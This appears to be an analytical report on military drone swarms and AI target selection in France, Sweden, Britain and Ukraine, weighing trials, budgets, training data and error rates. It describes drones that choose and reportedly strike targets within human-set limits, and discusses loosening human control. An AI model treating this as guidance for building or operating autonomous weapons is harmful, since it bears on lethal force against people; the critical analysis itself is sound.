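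Bignon said that AI would appoint a new leader if a pack lost its old one. Having a leader makes planning simpler than an auction among equals, but the survivors have to agree on a successor, and a pack split in two by jamming could end up with two leaders. Bignon's suggested uses for swarms include deception, supplying soldiers who cannot safely move, and raids that combine jamming with attacks on air defences, supply lines and command posts.

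Lenseigne pointed to the more practical problem of packing hundreds of drones into containers and keeping them charged until they are needed. Trials with seven quadcopters will provide little evidence about how to do this.

France's broader project is Pendragon, a first robotic combat unit that is to combine flying drones and ground robots under AI-based command. C4ISRNET reported in 2025 that a first demonstration was planned for 2026 and operational deployment for 2027. By July 2026 the official description was more modest. In *The Drone War*, senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) wrote that the project would "trial" a first unit by 2027. The full French text, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, uses the equivalent verb, *expérimenter*. The deployment may have been delayed, or the unit planned for 2027 may always have been an experiment.

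The senators called Pendragon necessary but too small, and concluded that France "is not ready for a robot war". Their evidence is mostly about quantity. France has a few thousand drones, whereas Ukraine uses nearly 15,000 a day. SwarmMaster could let one pilot operate seven drones instead of one. That would ease the problem of training and keeping pilots, which the senators also describe, but it would not give France more drones.

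The budget figures support the senators' conclusion. France's military plan for 2024 to 2030 originally set aside €5 billion for drones, but nearly 90 percent was for a few large programmes such as a long-endurance aircraft and a combat drone. That left little more than €500 million over seven years for everything else, including cheap, expendable drones. A revision raised the total to €8.4 billion, but the senators say only 28 percent of the allocated money had been spent between 2024 and 2026. France also secured €15.1 billion under SAFE, a European defence funding scheme, and assigned €490 million of it to drones.

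Le Gleut and colleagues recommend a programme of at least €1 billion for robotic warfare, modelled on Britain's Asgard, and new centres for testing drones and AI in realistic conditions. As part of their argument, they estimate that an opponent in Ukraine finds a countermeasure to a new technology in about six weeks. The first sales of SwarmMaster will come more than two years after the COHESION flights, enough time for about 19 such cycles. Thales can update software faster than it can develop a new product, but only if French units use the system enough to discover what has stopped working.

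The senators also want to loosen the rules on human control, mainly so that France can defend itself against drones too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Thales promises a human in the loop. Under the senators' model, the operator would instead set conditions in advance and the weapon would act within them. They call this "on the loop", but that term usually means a human can still intervene, and their example is a missile that nobody can redirect after launch. If attack drones followed this model, a swarm could strike after its link failed, but the operator would no longer approve each strike.

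## Sweden: Saab's infantry swarm and a drone that chose its own target

Thales is starting with seven drones under one operator. Sweden had already announced software for up to 100 drones in January 2025. Saab's swarm was for surveillance and did not attack anything. A year after the announcement, the Swedish company Scaleout Systems tested a single drone that picked out a vehicle and, according to press reports, attacked it.

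### One soldier and up to 100 drones

Defence Minister Pål Jonson presented the swarm at a conference in Sälen with the army chief, Jonny Lindfors, and the head of the Swedish aerospace and defence company Saab. The armed forces, the procurement agency FMV and the defence research agency FOI had spent 12 months secretly developing it with Saab. According to the trade site Nordic Defence Sector, one soldier can control up to 100 drones. AIAA's *Saab Providing Drone Swarming Capability for Sweden’s Armed Forces* (2025) adds that each drone weighs less than 25 kilograms.

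*Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a public video in which only ten quadcopters take off in formation and send back pictures from above a snowy forest. The video is weak evidence that the drones cooperate, because a pre-programmed formation could do the same, and it is no evidence for the figure of 100.

The swarm's tasks are reconnaissance and surveillance. Saab supplies the software but not the drones, which can carry different sensors, payloads and radios. A Saab spokesperson told Gosselin-Malo that a single operator assigns tasks to one or more swarms, for instance on a mobile phone. The soldier operating the swarm does not need to be a drone pilot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech*. DroneXL (2025) reports that the drones coordinate their tasks and return to recharge by themselves.

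The automatic recharging may matter more to infantry than it sounds, because small quadcopters can fly for only about 30 minutes. If each drone spends five minutes flying out, five flying back and an hour charging, it can watch the area for 20 minutes in every 90. Keeping ten drones overhead would then take 45, with one landing every two minutes, which is more than a soldier with other duties could manage by hand. On the same assumptions, a swarm of 100 would keep about 22 overhead.

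A phone screen also limits what the soldier can check. Looking at 22 video feeds for five seconds each would take almost two minutes, so software has to pick out the images worth seeing. The video's narrator promises that AI will do this. The soldier might never see a vehicle that the software overlooks.

### After the announcement

The infantry regiment I 13 in Falun was to receive the swarm first, and the army planned to test it at the Arctic Strike exercise in March 2025. FMV and Saab took part in the exercise. Defence Industry Europe's *Milrem Robotics integrates Saab’s Sirius Compact sensor with THeMIS UGV* describes a ground robot that carried a Saab sensor there, but includes no results for the swarm. It is unclear how the swarm performed and whether I 13 now uses it.

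Norway's army has received swarm drones, but the delivery was the start of a trial. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, announced in *The Army has received its first swarm drones* that combat units would test them operationally, using software based on the institute's own research. In September 2026, hartpunkt's *Drohnenkriegsführung* reported that Norway and Sweden had jointly tested ground robots working with aerial drones, though it is uncertain whether Saab's software was used.

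Sweden has meanwhile continued to fund more basic work. *Autonomous swarm monitoring and AI-based target tracking*, a project summary from the state innovation agency Vinnova, describes a SEK 750,000 grant for a project in which two drones monitor an area together. The project ended in July 2026. Another project on Vinnova's list led to a follow-on order after a demonstration in late May. Vinnova may simply want more suppliers, but the grants also suggest that cooperation between even a few drones was not yet routine.

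Sweden bought paired scout and attack drones from the Danish company Nordic Wing, Army Technology reported in August 2026. The Astero scout finds a target and coordinates the Raptor 2's attack, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The purchase followed the decision to invest in unmanned systems set out in the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *More than SEK 5.3 billion to enhance drone and space capabilities* (2026).

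An exercise in Sweden in 2026 also showed how much drones can achieve without a swarm. Ukrainian FPV pilots, each flying one drone at a time, played against NATO units. In Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*, the pilots recall losing count after destroying more than 30 pieces of equipment. NATO's jamming hardly affected them. No swarm took part, so the exercise can't show whether one would have done better. But a swarm has to compete with pilots this skilled, and Sweden would need years to train many of them.

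### The test at Karlskoga

Scaleout's test took place in January 2026, but the technology press covered it only in September. The company is a spin-off from Uppsala University with about 20 staff, according to the industry association SOFF. Its software lets machines run and update AI models without sending their data to a central computer. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that Scaleout was selected for a NATO programme.

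The NATO body is DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which supports companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Scaleout describes its project there, FEDAIR, as a way of updating AI models securely on devices in conflict zones. In the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, "NATO-backed" refers to DIANA's support for the company and does not mean that NATO ordered the strike test or approved the weapon.

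Scaleout's own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), describes one drone flying at Karlskoga at −18°C. The software found and ranked targets, followed one, and found it again after losing sight of it. Scaleout places the flight "deep in the Swedish arctic", but Karlskoga lies about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.

The claim that the drone struck a target comes from the press, and Scaleout does not mention it. InternetUA, relaying TechRadar, reports that the drone detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. According to the same article, the host, BAE Systems Bofors, did not mention the hit in its press release on the three-day event, but this proves little because about 20 companies took part. Still, the evidence that the drone chose its own target is better than the evidence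 that it carried out the strike.

The accounts also differ on other details:

| | Scaleout, February 2026 | Press reports, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | One Airolit S1 | One BAE Systems ALMA |
| Targets | Missile launcher, command vehicle and radar vehicle | Armoured engineering vehicle |
| End of the mission | Pursuit of the target | An explosive charge dropped on the target |
| Person's part during the flight | No operator during the pursuit | A pilot on standby who did not intervene |
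| Number of runs | Not published | Not published |

The two names may refer to the same drone, since Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* calls the event the "ALMA Demo". The engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of the three target types, or the press may have described a different flight.

Scaleout reports no failed mission, but heavy fog made it harder for the software to recognise objects, and the software sometimes lost the target during the pursuit. The company says the final estimate of the target's position was off by one to two metres. That figure doesn't measure whether the drone had identified the vehicle correctly, and Scaleout published no count of missed vehicles or false alarms.

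*Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) says in its headline that the drones need "no human input and zero external comms". But the radio link stayed up throughout the test, so the test did not show whether the software could work without it. Scaleout also lists GPS drift as a source of error, so the drone seems to have used satellite navigation, which an enemy can also jam.

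### What people settled and what the machine settled

The drone did not choose freely among everything it could see. People defined the mission and pressed the start button, and Amir's headline mentions a "human-drawn map". The division of decisions was roughly as follows:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Where to search | A person, on a map before the flight |
| Which kinds of object count as targets | People, before the flight |
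| What makes one target more important than another | People, through criteria set for the mission |
| How long permission to attack lasts | Not published |
| When to start | A person, by pressing a button |
| Whether an object in view is a target, and where it is | The software |
| Which target to attack | The software, from its ranking |
| Whether to go on looking for a lost target | The software |
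| When to attack | The software, with a pilot on standby |

The ranking gives people some influence over the choice, but they cannot foresee the result. In an invented and much simplified example, the software multiplies a target's value by its confidence that it has recognised the target correctly. People give a missile launcher a value of 10 and a radar vehicle a value of 6. If the software identifies a radar vehicle with 90 percent confidence, it scores 5.4. A lorry misidentified as a launcher with only 60 percent confidence scores 6 and comes first. Giving launchers a high value also makes the software more likely to attack something that may not be one. A minimum confidence level would help, but someone has to choose it before seeing the scene.

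The test had a human on the loop if the standby pilot could see the chosen target and stop the attack. Scaleout advertises the same software for use without a link, in which case no human would be on the loop.

Weapons that choose a target within limits set by people are not new. InternetUA cites the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s that can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Sweden's artillery also has the BONUS shell, which, according to BAE Systems, releases two submunitions that can independently identify armoured vehicles. The Harpy detects radar signals, which ordinary cars do not emit, and BONUS submunitions search only while they fall. Scaleout's drone can search for longer than they can and identifies vehicles by their appearance, so there is more time for the scene to change and more scope to mistake one vehicle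 for another.

### Between the map and the strike

In Auterion's Florida test, the operator authorised attacks on particular targets, whereas in the Swedish procedure the person approves a description of a target and an area to search. The drone may therefore attack a vehicle that was not there when the person marked the area on the map.

Several things could change in the meantime:

- Civilians or friendly troops could enter the area.
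- The crew of a military vehicle could surrender, or another weapon could already have destroyed the vehicle.
- The target could drive out of the area. Scaleout describes a drone that follows moving targets, but not whether it turns back at a boundary.
- The target could disappear behind trees and a similar vehicle could come out. The drone might then follow the wrong one.
- A more valuable target could appear. Scaleout says the system can react to it without the operator, so even a pilot who had been content with the first choice would have to judge the second in the time left.

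The longer the delay, the more likely it is that a civilian vehicle will enter the area. Scaleout gives a range of 5 kilometres and a speed of roughly 20 metres per second, so a flight to full range takes just over four minutes. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one arrives during the flight is about 13 percent. If the permission remains valid for two hours, the chance rises to about 98 percent. Most of those vehicles would be unharmed if the software recognised them correctly, but the person who drew the map could no longer assume that the area was empty.

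A small area and a short time limit therefore leave more of the decision to the person than a large area that stays open all day. The place also matters, because the machine has much more to decide on a road through a village than in an area of sea with one known warship. Testing at Karlskoga can't show how well the method works on a village road, because the organisers of a test range can control which vehicles are present.

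Having an operator approve each strike also has weaknesses. The operator needs a working link, may see only a poor image, and may accept whatever the software proposes. In Auterion's Maryland test, the scene had only seconds to change after the operator marked the tank, but a jammer could have prevented the marking. The risk of jamming is the main military argument for letting a drone choose its own target within an area. Whether the law accepts a strike decision made in advance depends on more than the technology.

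### Coordination without target choice, and the reverse

The two Swedish systems are opposites in this respect, and Auterion's Florida swarm resembles Saab's:

| System | Did several drones work as a group? | Did software choose what to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Saab's swarm, January 2025 | Yes, ten in the video | No, it carried out surveillance |
| Auterion in Florida, January 2026 | Yes, three | No, the operator assigned the targets |
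| Scaleout at Karlskoga, January 2026 | No, one drone | Yes, within limits set by people |

If ten copies of Scaleout's drone saw the same scene and did not communicate, they could all rank the same vehicle first and waste up to nine charges on it.

Scaleout calls swarm coordination "the logical next step". Its drone already stores what it detects in a form that other drones could receive when a radio link is available, and the company expects the drones to divide up search areas and hand targets to one another. SOFF lists Saab and FMV, which are behind the Swedish swarm, among Scaleout's customers and partners, but that does not mean they plan to combine the two systems.

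If drones handed targets to each other, one drone's mistake could spread to another. If one drone mistook a lorry for a launcher in fog, a second could receive the position and set off to attack before seeing the lorry itself. Requiring the second drone to identify the target again would catch some of these errors, but if both ran the same recognition software, they could easily make the same mistake.

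## Britain: army trials and battlefield data

Fog made it harder for Scaleout's software to recognise objects at Karlskoga. Such software also depends on the pictures it is trained on, and Britain tried to get more of these in 2026. Soldiers labelled some by hand during an army experiment with drone swarms, and in September Ukraine agreed to let British companies train their software on millions more from the war.

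### The army's experiment with its allies

Soldiers, scientists, companies and universities try out new military technology every year at the Army Warfighting Experiment. The British Army focused the 2026 experiment on swarms and brought in troops from the United States and Australia, its partners in the AUKUS security pact. The experiment lasted three weeks near Copehill Down, a training site on Salisbury Plain. Participants spent the first two weeks preparing and planning. In the third, the three nations took turns flying missions to test how well their systems exchanged data.

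The army considers this exchange its biggest achievement. A British swarm sends what it finds to a British server, which passes it to American and Australian servers "straight away". That gives three headquarters the same information, but the flights probably did not test whether a British drone and an American one can divide a task between them, because the nations took turns.

The army did not name the drone types or say how many drones it used. It also published no transmission times, count of lost reports or recognition scores. On the published evidence, the experiment was a demonstration, although it was meant to test something measurable.

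The three countries also had to agree in advance on rules for what a swarm may do. These rules are more pressing when the countries share a picture of the battlefield, because one country's drones may find a target that another country's drones then attack. The army did not publish the rules.

The third part of the work was sharing training data for AI. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards called entering images of battlefield objects "a mammoth task". If labelling an image takes 30 seconds, one soldier would need about 83 hours to label 10,000 images and around 23 years of full-time work to label five million. The army plans a much bigger experiment in 2027, which will mix real and simulated drones to reach the size of swarm it might use in a battle.

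### Eight quadcopters in Wales

The eight quadcopters that carried out a simulated bombing in Wales in April 2026 came from a separate programme, "Software Defined Swarms". In February, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, gave Applied Intuition UK a contract for the programme's first phase. The company, founded in 2025, supplies the autonomy software and leads a group of five British firms and universities, including Evolve Dynamics, which makes the quadcopters.

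RBC-Ukraine reports that the partners developed the swarm in four months, with help from Ukraine, and that Applied Intuition had made more than 200 test flights by May. It is unclear how Ukraine helped or how the company counts flights. If it counts each drone separately, 200 flights could be 25 outings by a group of eight drones.

The demonstration is weak evidence that one person can run eight drones, because each drone had its own pilot standing by. Guy Hennings Haahr of Applied Intuition says in Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) that this was a safety requirement for the day. The requirement is reasonable, and the pilots may never have touched the controls, but the company did not publish how often they intervened.

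The scenario also included larger fixed-wing drones with a range of about 80 kilometres, but these did not fly. One of the two control posts, in a shipping container, was notionally 80 kilometres behind the front line. The organisers had shortened the real distances, so the drones probably never had to work over a radio link that long.

BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, is working on how a person commands a swarm. Its subsidiary Malloy Aeronautics describes a controller that accepts spoken or written language. The operator states an objective, and the software turns it into tasks for several machines, which reorganise themselves if one drops out. Malloy says it has demonstrated coordinated behaviour with air and ground systems, but gives no numbers or results.

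Orders in plain language are quick to give but easy to misunderstand. "Stop anything that crosses the bridge" could mean report vehicles, block them or attack them. A safe controller would have to translate the order into an area, a time limit, a list of permitted targets and whether force is allowed, then show these to the operator before the drones act. Malloy promises to preserve the operator's "authority" but has not described such a step.

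### How software learns to recognise a target

Engineers usually train target recognition in four steps:

1. People collect images, draw a box around each object of interest and give it a label such as "tank" or "lorry".
2. Engineers set some of the images aside for testing.
3. A training program runs the remaining images through a neural network, compares the network's boxes and labels with the human ones, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times.
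4. Engineers run the trained network on the images they set aside and count its mistakes.

The test images must be new to the network, because a network can score well on images it has memorised. This is easy to get wrong with video, because frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. If one is in the training set and another is in the test set, the score will be too high. Engineers can avoid this by putting all the frames from one flight in the same set.

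The network can miss a target or raise a false alarm by labelling something harmless as a target. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles and 980 are cars, tractors, sheds and other harmless objects. The software finds 90 percent of the military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of everything else. It gives 18 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. More than half its alerts are wrong, even though it classifies 98 percent of the harmless objects correctly, because harmless objects far outnumber military vehicles.

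Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

| Situation (1,000 objects) | Correct alerts | False alerts | Targets missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets, 90% found, 2% false alarms | 18 | About 20 | 2 | 48% |
| The same software, set to be stricter: 70% found, 0.5% false alarms | 14 | About 5 | 6 | 74% |
| Bad weather: 60% found, 5% false alarms | 12 | 49 | 8 | 20% |
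| Only 2 targets, 90% found, 2% false alarms | About 2 | About 20 | Usually none | 8% |

Engineers can raise the confidence the software needs before it gives an alert. This reduces false alarms but leaves more targets undetected. The right setting depends on what an alert triggers. An analyst at a screen can dismiss a false alert in seconds, but a drone that attacks without human approval may destroy a tractor and kill its driver.

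Several things make results in the field worse than in the test:

- **Weather and light.** Fog and rain blur outlines, and snow changes the background. A thermal camera shows a running engine clearly, but a vehicle that has stood in the cold all night may look much like the ground around it.
- **Camouflage and decoys.** Nets and branches break up the shape the network learned, which leads to misses. Inflatable tanks produce false alarms.
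- **New equipment.** A network only has the labels its trainers gave it. It may overlook a new vehicle or label it as the nearest thing it knows. Even a familiar tank can become hard to recognise after its crew welds a metal cage over it.

More varied pictures help with all of these. Ukraine's defence ministry runs a separate data platform, Brave1 Dataroom. In *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, the ministry lists finding concealed equipment and personnel among the platform's uses.

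### Ukraine's Avengers data

Avengers Labs is the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's platform for training AI on footage from the war. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the Ukrainian armed forces' command-and-control software. YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026) adds that the platform holds sensor data with more than 6 million object detections, and that the images come from daylight and thermal cameras.

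The six million detections include repeat detections of the same objects. A camera that films one tank for ten seconds at 25 frames per second can produce 250 of them. Variety matters more than the total, and the collection seems varied, since UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* reports that the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights.

Ukraine has already used the data to train a system that examines more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry says the system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. In the example above, that would be 14 of the 20 military vehicles. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate what share of the system's alerts are correct. The 70 percent may also be too high, since the ministry can only count targets that someone eventually found. Its count would leave out a well-hidden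 gun that both the software and the analysts missed.

On 25 September 2026 Ukraine announced that Britain would be the first foreign partner to use the platform. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that no other country had gained access to the training system itself. Up to 12 British companies can take part. They must train their models inside a secure environment and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases with a delay to protect its troops. A company that later finds a fault in its model will therefore have to return to the platform to examine the training images.

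Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID) chooses the companies through a competition. Its subjects include target recognition, decisions distributed among several machines, and missions with poor communications, and the aim is to develop swarms that a few operators can direct. Proposals must benefit both Britain and Ukraine, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine Avengers Battlefield Dataset to Twelve Firms* (2026), and the ministry gave no funding figure. The winners must wait for Ukrainian export approval, which Kyiv expected to take a few weeks.

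The competition follows an agreement that the two governments signed in Kyiv on 24 August. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is not legally binding and says the two governments will start with pilot projects. The first two projects have little direct connection to swarms. One uses buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders, including protesters, at military bases, and the other concerns low-power AI chips that could go into drones. In *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, Rozouvan (2026) reported that a defence source told Janes three days after the signing that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

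The data is most useful for training software to recognise targets. It shows how a vehicle looks through a drone's camera in a real attack, with its crew trying to escape. British companies could not get this from photographing captured tanks or building computer models of them. UNITED24 describes footage of drivers swerving and soldiers jumping aside, which could help software follow a target during the final approach.

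The footage will be less useful for teaching drones to cooperate. Video from a single drone does not show which messages ten drones should exchange or how they should divide an area. It also does not show what the camera would have seen if the software had turned left where the pilot turned right, so companies still need simulators and test flights to train a swarm's behaviour.

The collection has gaps even for recognition. Ukrainian crews point their cameras at the enemy, so it probably contains a much larger share of military objects than a drone would film over a town. A model tested only on these images might produce many more false alarms elsewhere than expected. Ukrainian fields also look different from the forests of Estonia or northern Norway.

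The British Army wants its software to tell friendly forces from enemy ones. Pictures of British and allied vehicles will have to come from other sources, such as the images that soldiers labelled near Copehill Down. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72, so to tell whose T-72 it is, the software would need further information, such as markings or the reported positions of friendly units.

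### The Defence Investment Plan

In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, the British government promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms" (quoted by RUSI). RUSI's analyst uses "swarm" loosely to mean several machines under one operator, and present technology could achieve this.

Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), an overview by a campaign group, gives total military spending of £298 billion over four years, with about £5 billion for drones and slightly more for AI. Army Technology, techUK's *DefTech and the DIP* and Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* provide more detail:

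| Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors with weapons | £1.8 billion | Drone Wars UK |
| Cheap, expendable autonomous systems | £650 million | Army Technology |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre | £310 million | Dods Political Intelligence |
| Project NYX, up to 24 armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters | £220 million | Dods Political Intelligence |
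| Taskforce RAID, with swarms as one of its first four missions | £100 million | techUK |
| Air-launched drones and other payloads, including swarming ones | £50 million | Dods Political Intelligence |

Only the last two entries mention swarms. If Taskforce RAID divided its money equally among its missions, swarms would get £25 million. Swarms could also benefit from the larger entries, because they need cheap drones and a network to carry their reports, but the amount that will go to swarm software is unclear. Before the plan appeared, John Healey, then defence secretary, had separately announced more than £100 million in initial funding for land drone swarms, according to Janes.

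Companies have complained most about the wait for the defence plan. The government had intended to publish it in autumn 2025, but military leaders and the Treasury could not agree on the cost, according to AsiaOne's *Britain sets out a plan for future defence* (2026). The delay lasted at least seven months, longer than Applied Intuition and its partners needed to develop their swarm. In May, Applied Intuition was still waiting for the ministry to decide on further funding. Industry representatives warned that the delay put whole projects at risk and could bankrupt smaller firms, which have fewer other customers.

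Criticism continued after the plan was published. Airforce Technology argued that an extra £15 billion over four years was too slow an increase to deter Russia. RUSI's analyst thought the plan had sent industry a good signal, but saw the armed forces' reluctance to buy drones that may soon be obsolete as another obstacle. Software updates weaken that objection because they can improve drones an army already owns. Soldiers also need to practise with real drones to learn what a swarm is useful for.

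Some money has since reached companies through a separate £180 million scheme for British AI. In *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced the first two contracts on 2 December, together worth £5.1 million, or about 3 percent of the total. The defence company Arondite received £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the underlying systems. The Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use its platform, Cobalt, to coordinate missions. If the method works for target recognition, the forces could replace a model that fails to recognise new equipment without buying a new swarm.

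## Ukraine: small swarms in combat

Ukraine has sent coordinated groups of drones into battle. The Wall Street Journal first described these attacks in September 2025. According to an extract in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, three drones flew to a Russian position at night and coordinated the timing of their strike among themselves. They ran software from Swarmer, a company that Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded in 2023. Analysts regarded the attacks as the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat.

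### Swarmer's combat record

The most specific evidence comes from a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines, about a year before the article, and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer usually flew three drones at a time and said others had flown as many as eight. Kupriienko said the company had tested up to 25 together. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an undated summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports a planned test with 100 drones and a design limit of 690.

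One hundred missions in about a year is roughly two a week. The unit presumably finds the software useful if it keeps using it, and repeated use is better evidence than a staged demonstration. But the officer's account includes no count of failed missions, lost drones or targets hit. Even the HX-2 figure of five hits in 14 attacks is more informative about results.

Swarmer's own totals are much larger. Kupriienko told Defense One in September 2025 that soldiers had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software. A month later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) reported over 82,000. By February 2026 Swarmer claimed more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, and in November Swarmer (2026) gave the same figure with its third-quarter results. The total grew by at least 4,500 a month between October and February. At that pace it would have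 reached about 140,000 by November, so either use has slowed sharply or the company has stopped updating the number.

None of these statements defines "mission". The figure probably includes flights by single drones that carried the software, since reaching 100,000 with group attacks like the officer's would take 1,000 units making 100 attacks each. Even if every mission had involved three drones, the total would be 300,000 flights, or about 20 days of Ukrainian drone use at the 15,000 a day that the French senators reported.

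These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Drone Swarms Go to War* that coordinated swarms are "a battlefield staple". They fit better with Tollast's finding in the RUSI commentary that nobody has used swarms in Ukraine on a meaningful scale. Kupriienko's own assessment, published in May in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), was similarly that cooperative autonomy had not yet become widespread.

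### Who does what in a three-drone mission

In the mission the officer described as common, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs, up to 25 each, to attack a trench. Three people run it: a planner, a navigator and an operator. The published accounts describe only the operator's work in any detail. Put together, they give this sequence:

1. The operator sets a zone in which the drones will look for an enemy position.
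2. The scout flies there, sends back video and maps a route for the bombers.
3. The operator orders a strike on a target marked in the video.
4. The bombers settle which of them attacks first, and when, from their distance to the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs.
5. If one bomber runs low on battery, the other adapts. They keep attacking until the software recognises that the target is destroyed, or until the operator aborts the mission.

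The accounts disagree about the third step. In the extract on Slashdot, the operator gives the drones a zone and a command to engage once they spot an enemy position, so the operator gives permission in advance and may never look at the particular trench. In *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator sees the target before ordering the strike, which puts a human in the loop. Kupriienko supported the second version in October 2025, telling Euromaidan Press that commanders gave permission for a specific target. Kupriienko said the software could cancel a task or change the target, but a person made the final decision to strike. Different units may use the software differently.

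An operator can limit transmissions to one a minute to make jamming harder. An order to abort might then be delayed by up to a minute, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 600 metres.

Kupriienko defines a swarm as strictly as Bates and Quick do. Every drone must know everything about all the others and be able to make decisions, and there can be no leader or single point of failure. The three-drone mission probably doesn't meet this definition. If the operator needs the scout's video to approve a target, losing the only scout before approval would end the attack, however well the two bombers cooperate. A second scout would solve the problem but would need its own preparation and video link.

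Kupriienko told Kryzhanivska that larger groups would follow a different procedure. Ten drones would receive an area and a task, such as finding and striking any tanks or jamming equipment there, and would follow preset priorities. Whoever assigns the task would be responsible for making sure that the area, a "kill box", contains no civilians. Scaleout's Swedish test used a similar procedure with one drone. Kupriienko's reason for deciding so much in advance is that a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong but not when a whole swarm does. If that is right, the approval method Swarmer described in 2025 works partly because the groups are small.

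### Pasika and Nexus

The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering also lets one operator handle several drones, but its system, Pasika (Ukrainian for "apiary"), leaves more of the work to the person. MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a repost of a Forbes article by David Hambling, explains that the operator picks areas on a map and the drones fly there without getting in each other's way, then wait. The operator switches between the drones' video feeds, chooses a target and attacks it, sometimes with another company's guidance software steering the drone on its final approach. Sine's founders say Pasika is "not an autonomous swarm".

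Soldiers have used Pasika in combat, so far with small numbers of drones. Sine says Pasika has raised "operational efficiency" to between three and five times that of ordinary FPV work, but did not explain what it measured. A gain of that size could come just from reducing the time pilots wait for drones to reach the target area, even if the drones hit no more often. Suppose the flight there takes ten minutes and an attack takes two. A pilot who flies five drones one after another needs 60 minutes. With Pasika, all five fly out together in ten minutes and the operator spends another ten attacking with each in turn, so the work takes a third of the time. A fivefold gain would need 25 drones, and the last would have to hover for 48 minutes.

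Pasika also depends on Sine's radio modules, which carry data and replace satellite navigation. The modules measure how long a radio signal takes to arrive, a method that The Next Web's *Ukrainian drones to evade Russian jamming with new alternative to GPS* (2025) calls time of flight. The delay gives the distance, and distances to several modules at known places give a position. The signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error of a tenth of that shifts the measured distance by about 30 metres. That is accurate enough for a drone to reach an area, but not to hit a vehicle. More than 100 Ukrainian drone manufacturers have built in Sine's modules or some features of Pasika, though their drones may not all be able to fly in groups.

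Intelic, a software company in Amsterdam, works on connecting systems from different manufacturers. *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems 'talk' on Ukraine's battlefield* (Deutsch and Biesemans, 2026) reports that Intelic has opened an office in Kyiv and is helping Ukrainian forces. An Intelic engineer said that a brigade may have drones from several suppliers, each with its own screen, and that the company's Nexus software brings them into one system.

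The test the reporters describe took place at a disused Dutch airbase in late September. Nexus combined data from several companies' radars and cameras to identify a mock attacker, a reconnaissance drone confirmed it, and a person decided to launch the interceptor. Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous. The test demonstrated data sharing, and the drones did not have to divide up a task. Intelic's work in Ukraine may well be useful, but without results from a Ukrainian brigade it isn't yet evidence about swarms in combat.

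### Why the groups stay small

Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that one operator could control 20 drones or more, and that the main limit was physical work rather than software. A team has to carry, prepare and check each drone. If a team takes ten minutes per drone, it can have three ready in half an hour, but 25 would take more than four hours. Finished drones would sit near the front while the team prepared the rest, and the enemy might find them. Extra teams would shorten the wait but cancel some of the labour savings expected from the software.

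This also qualifies the best-known figure for Swarmer's benefits, the cut in crew from nine people to three. Defense One lists those three as a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator, so the count seems to leave out the people who carry and prepare the aircraft. If each of three drones needs two such helpers, the total crew falls from 15 people to nine, a cut of 40 percent instead of 67.

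Radio capacity is a second limit. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the network. Kupriienko's definition of a swarm is demanding here, because every drone has to keep every other one informed. The number of messages in one round of updates depends on how they travel:

| Drones | Each drone broadcasts once to all | Each drone sends to every other one separately |
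|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 |
| 25 | 25 | 600 |
| 690 | 690 | 475,410 |

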